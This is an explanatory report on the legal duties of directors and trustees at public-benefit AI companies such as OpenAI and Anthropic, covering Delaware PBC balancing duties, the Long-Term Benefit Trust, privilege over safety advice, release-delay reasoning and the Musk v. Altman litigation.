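# Trustee and Board Duties at Public-Benefit AI Companies, and Access to the Safety Advice They Obtain

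## What a public-benefit AI company is and who oversees it

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document it files with a state, names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are both Delaware PBCs. OpenAI also answers to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Both bodies exist to protect the mission of the company they oversee.

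Both bodies get most of their authority from the power to choose directors. Neither builds models, so they depend heavily on what the company's staff and advisers tell them about whether a particular model is safe. General company, trust and evidence law governs most of this relationship, and no court has yet applied it to either structure.

### Stockholders, directors and officers

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect a board of directors. The board picks the chief executive, oversees the senior managers (the officers) and makes the largest decisions. The officers hire everyone else and run the business. Stockholders don't manage the company, but they have power over the directors. As Anthropic explained when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock, so a director's own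 wealth moves with the share price. Nobody else has those rights. A customer, or someone who lives next to a data center, may have other claims against the company but has no say in who directs it.

Suits against directors usually allege a breach of fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else or for a purpose. The duty of care largely requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, so a director who votes to release a product without looking at the test results may breach it. Loyalty requires directors to put that person or purpose ahead of their own interests. A director who steers a computing contract to a firm she secretly owns may breach this duty even if the contract's terms are good.

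Lawyers have argued for most of a century over whether the board of an ordinary company may favor the public at its stockholders' expense. Anthropic took no side in that debate but observed that all the key mechanisms of accountability push directors toward serving stockholders' financial interests. That seems right even on the most generous reading of what the law permits, because directors find it hard to ignore the only people who can replace them.

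### What PBC status adds

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic has come to describe this duty in stronger terms. In 2023 it wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance these interests, and it called the result legal latitude. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the federal securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Anthropic tells investors that it is required to balance them. The later wording is closer to the statute, but boards still have a great deal of discretion because the duty assigns no weights to the three interests.

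Anthropic's case for the public-benefit corporation rests on externalities, the costs or benefits that a deal between two parties imposes on a third who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public mostly can't because it has no contract with the company. The larger the externalities, the worse one should expect the default rules of corporate governance to serve the public, and Anthropic expects those of AI to be unprecedentedly large, including national security risks and economic disruption. In the same announcement, the company conceded that the form lets directors weigh the public's interests but gives the public no way to hold them to it, since it doesn't change who can elect, remove or sue directors.

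A company can also give up the status without much public notice. Elon Musk's AI company xAI registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent, with the stated purpose of producing an overall material benefit for society and the environment. The Decoder reported at the time that Nevada law required the company to publish an annual report on its public impact, with an outside assessment. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to Nevada secretary of state records that CNBC reported on in 2025 and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarized. Musk was in litigation with OpenAI at the time of the change. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI alongside Anthropic as an AI company that had chosen the PBC form.

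Public benefit corporation status does not by itself create a body to protect the company's mission. OpenAI and Anthropic each added one, using different branches of law.

### Nonprofits and trusts

A charitable nonprofit corporation has directors and officers but no stockholders. It can earn money, and even own a very valuable business, but it cannot pay the profits out to insiders. Its directors have a fiduciary duty to serve its charitable mission. Since there is no owner to sue them if they stray, the law gives that role largely to a public official. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

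In a trust, one person, the trustee, holds property and must use it for someone else, the beneficiary, on terms set by the trust's creator. A family trust needs little outside oversight, because a beneficiary, such as a grandchild, who thinks the trustee is wasting the money can go to court.

The LTBT is a purpose trust, so its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose instead of to benefit named people. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, describe its design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's purpose mirrors the company's, and its main property is a special kind of Anthropic stock, Class T, which elects directors. Because the trust has no beneficiary who could enforce its terms, someone else must be able to. By the lawyers' 2023 account, the trust agreement gives that right to the company itself and to groups of stockholders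 who have owned enough of the company for long enough, all of whom have a financial interest in the business. The lawyers mention no official who speaks for humanity as Delaware's attorney general does for the OpenAI nonprofit. This looks like a real difference between the two structures, though a court might find a role for such an official if asked.

### OpenAI and Anthropic side by side

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Former employees and several charities petitioned the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, to block it. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent counsel and a financial adviser to analyze the deal. In 2025 OpenAI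 announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Two documents set the final terms that October: a memorandum of understanding with Bonta's office and a Statement of No Objection from Jennings's office. This report calls them the restructuring agreements.

Under those terms, the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the directors of the business, now OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove them. Fortune reported that Microsoft came out of the deal with 27 percent of the company, worth about $135 billion. That stake gives Microsoft no power to appoint a director, though in an ordinary company it would bring considerable influence over board elections. The charter also bars directors from considering anything but the mission on safety and security issues, so the balancing duty does not apply where safety and profit would conflict.

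Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, describe it as the first developer of frontier models to do so. According to Anthropic (2026), it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and the offering closed on November 20. The buyers received Class A stock, which has one vote per share. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains how little those votes decide. All the Class A shares together carry 49.9 percent of the general vote, and a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1 percent. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock, hold Class N shares and have no general vote. The general vote fills three of the seven board seats. The LTBT's Class T stock fills the other four but carries no claim on profits.

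Anthropic's trust chooses four of the company's seven directors, but this majority is slightly conditional. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to seat or remove one of its four directors, and that observers expect the founders to control that committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

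| | OpenAI Group PBC | Anthropic, PBC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit |
| Who appoints the directors | The OpenAI Foundation, all of them | The LTBT, four of seven (one with the nominating committee's consent); the general stockholder vote, in which the founders have 50.1 percent, the other three |
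| What directors weigh when safety is at stake | The mission only | Stockholders' money, the people affected and the mission |
| Who can intervene from inside the structure | The Foundation, by removing directors; its Safety and Security Committee, by halting a release | The LTBT, by removing the directors it elects |
| Who can intervene from outside | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | The company and qualifying groups of stockholders, by enforcing the trust's terms; a large enough supermajority of stockholders, by amending them (both on the 2023 terms) |
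| Shares on the stock market | No; no plan to list before 2027 | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Main sources | Delaware Department of Justice; Mascarenhas and Lipschultz | Anthropic; Zinner; Morley and colleagues |

Neither overseer runs the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the LTBT cannot dismiss the chief executive, but it can change who sits on the board, which could do so.

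The overseers also differ in how independent they are of the business. When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke was appointed as a trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) stressed that its trustees own no equity and are independent of management and investors. They serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose new ones. The Foundation's board is much less independent. The restructuring agreements gave it a year to have at least two directors who do not also sit on the PBC's board, a requirement that makes sense only if the two boards otherwise overlap heavily. A director on both boards sees what the company's board sees but has to oversee decisions she took part in, whereas a trustee has to oversee decisions without seeing all that the company's board sees.

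### Four kinds of safety-relevant advice

Directors and overseers mostly encounter safety questions through advice. For example, three weeks before a launch, testers at an AI developer might find that the new model gave usable help with a dangerous laboratory procedure in 11 of 200 attempts.

The safety team writes a memo recommending a two-month delay to a model's release. This kind of internal staff advice is probably the most common and the closest to the evidence, but the team works for people who may not want to hear it. The company might then ask an outside laboratory for a technical assessment based on its own tests, which would be limited by the access the laboratory gets. Next, an employee alleges that a manager saw similar results a month earlier and left them out of the board's papers. The directors hire a law firm to run an investigation, in which lawyers interview staff and read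 messages to establish what happened. Finally, the directors ask for a lawyer's opinion on whether releasing the model would break a safety statute and how much revenue the law allows them to give up by waiting.

These categories overlap in practice. A law firm may hire the laboratory to help it understand the tests, or in-house counsel may write two paragraphs of the safety team's memo. The boundaries still matter because a document's legal protection depends on who made it and why, and depends little on how it is labeled.

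### Confidentiality, privilege, work product and trade secrecy

People tend to call all of this material "confidential", which blurs four protections that work differently.

Confidentiality in the strict sense is a promise or duty not to pass information on, usually set out in a contract. The outside laboratory in the invented case would almost certainly have signed such a contract. It would bind the laboratory but would not by itself excuse anyone from obeying a subpoena.

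Attorney-client privilege is stronger. It gives the client the right to prevent compelled disclosure of confidential communications with a lawyer made to obtain legal advice, and courts generally uphold it no matter how useful the communications would be to the other side. It clearly covers the lawyer's opinion and usually covers the law firm's interviews, but it usually doesn't cover the safety team's memo, even if a lawyer is copied on the email.

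Work product is material prepared because of expected litigation. It need not be a communication with a lawyer, so it can include an expert's analysis that attorney-client privilege would not cover. Work-product protection is easier to overcome than privilege. In federal court, an opponent can get factual work product by showing substantial need and no reasonable way to obtain the equivalent elsewhere, though judges protect a lawyer's mental impressions much more strongly.

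A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights would be an obvious candidate, and the details of how testers got around its safeguards might be too. Trade secret law gives the owner a claim against people who improperly take, use or reveal the secret. It offers little protection against having to disclose the secret in a lawsuit, because judges routinely order companies to produce trade secrets while limiting who may read them.

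The leading American case on attorney-client privilege inside companies is the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States*. Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel sent questionnaires to managers around the world and interviewed many of them. The company told the authorities about the payments, and the IRS then demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. A lower court had limited the privilege to the few senior people who control a company's decisions. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because lawyers cannot advise a company well unless the employees who know what happened can talk to them freely.

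The Court also held that privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts, a distinction that matters a good deal for AI safety. A manager could refuse to reveal what he had told Upjohn's lawyers, but he could not refuse to say whether he had made a payment just because he had told a lawyer about it. The government could still question the employees itself. The Court acknowledged that reading the lawyers' notes would have been more convenient, but said convenience was not a good enough reason to allow it. *Upjohn* is a ruling on federal law. Delaware and California have their own privilege rules, but they draw the same basic line between communications and facts.

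In the invented case, the figure of 11 in 200 is a fact, and repeating it to counsel does not make it privileged. The test log that recorded it existed before any lawyer was involved, so it does not become privileged either. The law firm's conclusions and what the testers told the firm about who had seen the log are very likely privileged.

### Overseers who depend on the company they oversee

The distinction between facts and communications is most useful to someone who already knows which facts to ask for and has a right to an answer. Unlike a prosecutor with a subpoena, a trustee or nonprofit director often isn't in that position. The company's staff run the tests, keep the logs and decide what reaches the board. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to correct for this. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives whatever the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything further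 they get on safety. Anthropic's trustees can request information, which the company may withhold on certain grounds. But the chair's access doesn't cover information that staff never send to the board, and the trustees have to know that information exists before they can request it.

The law firm's report is often the summary an overseer would most want of what went wrong and who knew, and it is the document most strongly protected by privilege. The protection is reasonable because engineers who expected their interviews to end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit would say less, the lawyers would learn less, and the directors would get worse advice about safety. But it can also keep the report from people whose whole job is to check on the directors. A client usually waives the privilege by showing the material to an outsider, and one such disclosure might open the report to every future plaintiff.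 A company's lawyers can therefore have good reason to refuse a trustee's request even when nobody has anything to hide. No court has decided whether an LTBT trustee, or a Foundation director who does not sit on the PBC's board, counts as an outsider for this purpose.

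## Deciding a safety question as a director

Unlike a trustee, a director of the company can call in the head of the safety team, ask for the test logs and delay the vote until she has read them. Her legal duty in using those powers depends on the kind of organization she serves, so she has to work out which duty applies before she can say what a good decision would be.

### Which duty applies

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that these duties require directors to seek the highest long-term value for stockholders and let them consider other groups "only instrumentally to advance that end". Such a company can still spend heavily on safety, since accidents drive away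 customers and bring lawsuits, but its directors must link the spending, at least loosely, to the stockholders' eventual return.

Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, set specific rules for PBCs. Section 362 defines a public benefit to include reducing negative effects on people other than stockholders, so preventing harm counts. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance several interests, including those of people materially affected by the company's conduct. For an AI developer, these people could include users, workers whose jobs change and, if a model helps someone make a weapon, people living near the target.

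Section 365(b) limits this duty in two ways. First, a director owes no duty to members of the public based on their interest in the public benefit or on any interest that the company's conduct affects. Someone injured by a model might have an ordinary injury claim against the company but can't sue the directors for balancing badly. Second, when a decision calls for balancing, a director satisfies her duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

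Delaware created the PBC form in 2013, but its courts gave no direct guidance on it until July 29, 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). (Simmerman helped draft Anthropic's trust.) The case concerned MPower Financing, a student lender and PBC that was running short of cash in early 2025 and risked breaching the terms of its debt. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their share of the company from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. A committee of independent directors hired its own legal and financial advisers, checked whether anyone else would offer better terms, and approved the deal. Other stockholders sued.

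The plaintiffs relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 ruling that directors who sell control of an ordinary company must get the best value reasonably available for its stockholders. Nathan Cook, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, held that PBC directors have no such duty, because they can't pursue the price alone and also balance three interests. Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*, also dismissed the claims under section 365(b). He took the "ordinary, sound judgment" test to rule out only waste, which in corporate law means roughly giving the company's assets away for nothing. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members had no conflicts, and had challenged only the search for a better price, not how the committee balanced the other two interests.

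Cook left open whether a sale of control might require stricter review, in which a court would ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. His ruling comes from a trial court and concerns a financing, so applying it to a model release is an inference, but a fairly safe one because section 365(b) covers every decision that requires balancing.

### Getting informed

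A Delaware court will treat directors as uninformed if they were grossly negligent in gathering information. The standard example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a rail-car leasing company, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive. They had not read the agreement or asked for a valuation study. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had breached their duty of care, even though the sale price was well above the market price. A board that approved a new model based on a launch presentation, without reading the safety team's memo, would be in much the same position.

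Directors can't rerun the tests themselves, but Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives them a defense when they rely on other people's work. Directors who reasonably rely in good faith on expert advice shall "be fully protected", according to the language quoted in Richards, Layton & Finger's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware’s General Corporation Law* (2010). *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) lists the conditions: the directors must believe that the advice falls within the expert's professional competence, the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care, and the reliance must be in good faith. The section also covers reports from the company's own officers and employees, so directors can rely on the safety team's memo as well as on an outside laboratory's assessment.

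Each condition could easily fail at an AI company. A law firm that investigated who saw the test results is competent to report on that, but not to judge whether 11 usable answers in 200 attempts would help someone carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. An executive who wants to launch might pick a laboratory known for mild conclusions, which is hardly reasonable care. Good faith is the trickiest condition. If the laboratory writes on its second page that it had four days and could test only some of the safeguards, a director who reads that and still treats the assessment as clearing all of them is relying on something the laboratory never said.

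Section 141(e) protects directors who follow advice but doesn't require them to follow it. A board may reject the safety team's recommendation if it understands the recommendation and has reasons to disagree.

### Monitoring between decisions

Officers decide most things at a large company, and a safety problem may never reach the directors. Delaware courts have developed a separate duty for this situation, named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Court of Chancery case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings such problems to their attention. The Delaware Supreme Court later adopted the rule. A stockholder can now win by showing that the directors made no effort to set up such a system or consciously ignored its warnings. Allen thought this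 was possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on, and most such claims fail before trial.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries go ahead after the company shipped ice cream contaminated with listeria and three people died. Managers had been receiving reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it, and no rule that managers must report on it. The directors answered that the company had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court found this insufficient because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board itself had to try to monitor it.

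Few things, if any, are more central to an AI developer than what its models can do in the wrong hands. A board that took *Marchand* seriously would assign a committee to monitor safety and set written thresholds at which staff must report a result to the directors. In the invented case, a threshold of 5 usable answers in 200 would have required staff to send the directors the testers' findings, without anyone having to decide whether the directors should see them.

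However, courts have mostly applied this duty to breaches of the law, and they have been reluctant to hold directors liable for missing a business risk. Blue Bell operated under detailed food-safety rules. If a developer's model did great harm without the company breaking any law, its directors would probably have a better defense than Blue Bell's.

### Removing conflicts

Section 365(b) protects only a disinterested decision, so the board has to ask who stands to gain from the vote. Suppose the chief executive is a director and will receive a $40 million bonus if the model ships this quarter. She can brief the other directors and answer their questions, but she should leave before they deliberate.

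Stock is a harder case, because most directors own some and a delay may cost them money. Under section 365(c), owning stock does not alone create a conflict over a balancing decision, unless it would create one in an ordinary company. Treating stock ownership as a conflict would have disqualified most boards. But under this rule, a director with $50 million in shares will usually count as disinterested when she votes on a delay, even if it could cost her more than her salary.

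If too few disinterested directors remain, the board can hand the decision to a committee, as MPower's board did. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to consider doing this from the start. That seems especially wise for a release decision, where an interested executive may have framed the options long before the vote.

### An eight-week delay under four duties

Suppose the safety team wants eight weeks to fix the model that gave usable help in 11 of 200 attempts. Each week of delay would cost the company $150 million in profit, or $1.2 billion in all. The directors estimate that if someone used the model to cause a disaster, the company would lose $60 billion through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would suffer a further $400 billion of harm that the company would never have to pay for. The fix would cut the chance of such a disaster from 1.5 percent to 0.5 percent. No real board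 would have figures this exact, but they make it easier to see what each duty lets directors take into account.

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $0.6 billion to the company (1 percent of $60 billion) and $4 billion to everyone else (1 percent of $400 billion).

| Duty | What the directors count | Expected result of delaying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary company | The lost profit and the company's own avoided losses | A loss of $0.6 billion |
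| Balancing duty | The same, plus harm to other people, at weights the directors choose | A gain of $3.4 billion if a dollar counts equally whoever bears it |
| Nonprofit director | Harm to other people, and money only so far as it serves the mission | A gain of $4 billion, less whatever the mission loses with the money |
| Mission-only rule | The mission, here taken as avoiding harm to other people | A gain of $4 billion |

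On these figures, the directors of an ordinary company should launch. A court would probably let them delay, because under the business judgment rule it presumes that directors acted on good information and in good faith, and does not redo their calculations. The directors could argue that a disaster might cost the company far more than $60 billion, or that customers will pay for a reputation for care. But they would be unwise to write in the minutes that the delay will cost stockholders $600 million and that public safety justifies the loss.

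A PBC's directors can write that. The delay is the better choice if they value a dollar of harm to outsiders at more than 15 cents of stockholders' money, since $0.6 billion is 15 percent of $4 billion. But they can also launch. They would meet the test in section 365(b) if they had no conflicts, had read the memo and questioned the people who wrote it, and had concluded that the risk was overblown. Launching to earn $1.2 billion would not be waste. The balancing duty therefore permits the delay but does not require it.

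Suppose that a charity had developed the model itself. Its directors would have no stockholders' interests to weigh, but the $1.2 billion would still matter, because it could pay for safety research or more computing power. A director might honestly believe that the mission would suffer without the money. But she would have to justify the launch by its benefit to the mission, and on these figures that benefit would have to outweigh $4 billion of expected harm. Courts generally defer to nonprofit directors too, so a launch would not automatically be a breach.

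OpenAI accepted the mission-only rule in its restructuring agreements. Under it, directors who face a safety or security issue must ignore both the $1.2 billion and the company's own $60 billion exposure. Of the four duties, only this one bars a for-profit board from considering stockholders' money at all. However, a director might still argue that the mission needs the revenue, or that a less careful rival will take the customers, and a determined board could use either argument to justify almost any launch. The rule also applies only if someone first classifies the delay as a safety issue.

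Section 365(a) has no exception for safety, and no court has decided whether a charter can remove one of the three interests from the balance for a whole class of decisions. The statute doesn't set the weights, so a court might accept the provision as the company's own choice, but giving an interest no weight at all is an extreme choice.

### Recording the reasons

Whichever way the directors decide, they should write down why. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to show in their formal minutes and board papers that they considered each of the three interests. For the eight-week delay, useful minutes would record the memo and assessment the directors read, the questions they asked, the estimated cost, and what they thought the extra safety was worth. They would also note that the chief executive left before the vote.

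A sentence saying that the board "considered all stakeholders" would be much weaker evidence. In *Marchand*, the plaintiff had obtained Blue Bell's board minutes, which showed no regular discussion of food safety, and the court inferred that the board had no system for monitoring it. A stockholder who uses her inspection rights to look into a release will probably start with board minutes too. A board that did its work will therefore want records that prove it. Some directors conclude instead that keeping fewer records is safer, which may be true for a board that ignored its safety team.

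### Who can sue

A PBC's directors owe the public no duty to balance well, so only stockholders can enforce the balancing requirement, and section 367 excludes most of them. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of shares.

Before a company worth $1.5 trillion lists its shares, plaintiffs need 2 percent of its stock, or $30 billion. After listing, they need $2 million, or about 0.00013 percent. Before listing, only founders, large funds and corporate partners are likely to qualify, and many of them want the product released. Afterwards, 200 people with $10,000 of stock each could sue together. OpenAI is unlisted. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reported that it was worth $852 billion,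 which would make its threshold about $17 billion. At Anthropic, the $2 million threshold would be 24,097 shares at the $83 offering price.

Most of these suits would be derivative, meaning that the stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Besides meeting the threshold, the plaintiff must normally have owned stock when the directors made the decision. She must also ask the board to bring the suit itself, or show why asking would be pointless.

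Damages are unlikely. Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest who fails to meet the balancing requirement has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise, so such a clause would cover her. Simmerman and colleagues describe these clauses as customary. A court could still order a board to stop or reconsider.

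Section 367 applies only to suits that enforce the balancing requirement. As worded, it does not cover a claim that a director took a secret payment or that the board never tried to monitor safety, so a stockholder with a single share could bring either. Because courts treat a failure to monitor as a kind of disloyalty, the usual charter clause doesn't protect directors from damages for it. The directors of an AI developer may therefore face more personal risk from a failure-to-monitor claim under *Caremark* than from the balancing duty.

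A charity has no stockholders to sue its directors, and for a long time almost nobody in California except the attorney general could. In *Holt* (1964), the California Supreme Court allowed a charity's own trustees to sue too, partly because it saw practical problems in leaving enforcement to one official. The court was still wary of letting the public harass charities with lawsuits. Donors fall somewhere between trustees and the public, and Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI depended partly on whether donors can sue.

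### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued in federal court in California. By early 2026, his remaining claims were against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its co-founder Greg Brockman and Microsoft. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust requiring OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source, and that the defendants had breached it by building a closed, for-profit business. He also claimed fraud and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding a breach of fiduciary duty. The Free Press Journal reported that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman removed and OpenAI's 2025 restructuring reversed.

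In early 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit continued. She considered it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Fortune reported in March 2025 that she would have been inclined to stop the conversion if Musk had shown that one existed.

Gonzalez Rogers sent the main claims to trial in her order of January 15, 2026, which appears in full in FindLaw's *Elon Musk, et al. v. Samuel Altman, et al* (2026). OpenAI had argued that a donor has no standing (the right to bring a claim) to enforce a charitable trust. The second *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential 1959 summary of the law, does exclude the settlor (the person who creates a trust) from those who can enforce it, but Gonzalez Rogers followed the third *Restatement*, which includes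 the settlor. She also relied on a 2005 California case in which a donor who had endowed a professorship at UCLA sued when the university failed to appoint someone qualified. She held that Musk had standing as the settlor, and also because he had a special interest in how OpenAI used his gifts.

OpenAI also objected that Musk had given the money indirectly, mostly through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a sponsoring charity, which legally owns the money once it is paid in, though the donor can advise the charity where to send it. Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk still had standing because he had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so. She thought the opposite rule would greatly weaken enforcement for a large share of charitable trusts.

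The judge also ruled, with consequences beyond Musk's case, that California's statute on who may sue a charity applied to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that it did not, because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Her reason was that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and had its main office and activities there. The evidence conflicted on whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts, so that question went to trial.

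The trial began in April 2026. On May 18, after deliberating for about two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. A plaintiff had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022, with a third, in November 2021, for the remaining count. Musk maintained that he had not understood the extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. The defendants answered that he should have known much earlier. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018, and OpenAI had announced the arm publicly in March 2019.

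The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the aftermath, explains that jurors who found that a claim was filed too late were to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. As a result, neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

Musk promised to appeal but could not do so immediately because other parts of the case were unfinished. On May 19 he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. When Mondaq reviewed the case, some time after August 10, she had not entered one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. The remaining claims are mainly about competition law and false advertising, and OpenAI has counterclaims. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle everything. The appeal described by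 IBTimes Australia is in a separate trade secrets case brought by Musk's company xAI.

The standing ruling could help another donor who gave money for a stated purpose, but it is one federal judge's reading of California law, and other judges need not follow it. It would not help someone who was worried about a model but had given OpenAI no money.

### Whether anyone can enforce the balancing duty

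Together, the rules for PBCs make the balancing duty look almost impossible to enforce. People harmed by a reckless release can't sue over it. Stockholders can, but they are more likely to complain about their share price, as MPower's did. A stockholder who wanted more safety would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person could have agreed with them. Even then, she would probably recover nothing. Thirteen years passed before a Delaware court applied the duty in a written decision, and the directors won without a trial.

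The duty affects how directors decide, even if courts almost never reverse the result. Directors who want the protection of section 365(b) have to inform themselves and keep conflicted colleagues out of the vote, and they need records to prove that they did both. An ordinary company's directors have similar reasons to be careful, but they need a narrower range of information. In the release example, they could ignore the $400 billion of harm because the company would never pay for it, while a PBC's directors would have to find out about it.

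*Drakes Landing* does not rule out this reply, because the plaintiffs there conceded that the directors had no conflicts and never challenged how the directors treated the public benefit. A complaint that a board had launched a model without ever seeing its safety team's memo would make that challenge. After a listing, any investor with $2 million in shares could bring it. Company lawyers can foresee such a suit, which gives them a reason to show the board the memo.

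The duty also helps directors who choose safety. They can openly accept a $600 million loss to protect the public, and a stockholder who sues them for it must meet the same demanding standard.

But an informed and disinterested board can still read the memo and launch the next day. The objection is therefore right about outcomes, even though the reply is right about process. Whether a PBC without a mission-only rule delays a launch depends mostly on what its directors care about, and therefore on who chooses them.

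## Overseeing Anthropic as a benefit trustee

The five trustees of the LTBT choose most of Anthropic's directors but don't vote on whether to release a model. Trustees who think the company is about to make a dangerous mistake can ask questions and give advice, but their only binding power is to replace directors.

### Choosing the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees in 2023. Since then, the sitting trustees have filled vacancies "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined them. Consultation doesn't give Anthropic a veto, but trustees who rely on the company for most of what they know will probably avoid a candidate its managers strongly oppose.

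Trustees serve one-year terms, so one who neglects the job can be replaced within a year. But only the other trustees decide whether she returns, so five complacent trustees could keep re-electing one another.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* mentioned him among those with ties to effective altruism. He left the next year for a government job. The chair is now Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, and the recent additions are a lawyer (Cuéllar) and an economist (Ben Bernanke). This is less of a problem because the trustees' main task is to choose directors, and a former judge may be better at that than an alignment researcher. But trustees who can't recognize an alarming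 test result themselves will need to hire someone who can.

### What a trustee owes

A trustee must consider profit as well as safety, because the trust has the same purpose as the company. Morley and colleagues wrote that trustees, like directors, must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. Suppose that the directors, fully informed and acting honestly, rejected the safety team's eight-week delay and launched. A trustee could properly vote either to keep all of them or to replace them, because the trust's purpose, like the balancing duty, doesn't specify how much money a given amount of safety is worth.

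The more natural reading of this wording is that trustees may not ignore profit altogether but may support directors who give up a lot of it. A stockholder could still argue that the wording obliges trustees to see that Anthropic makes a profit. It probably also explains why the lawyers used a purpose trust instead of a charitable one. A charitable trust has to serve the public, and a trust whose purpose includes stockholders' returns would have had trouble qualifying.

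Trust law also requires trustees to take reasonable care. The trustees would find it hard to defend leaving a board seat empty for a year without a reason, or re-electing a director without asking how she had handled a serious incident.

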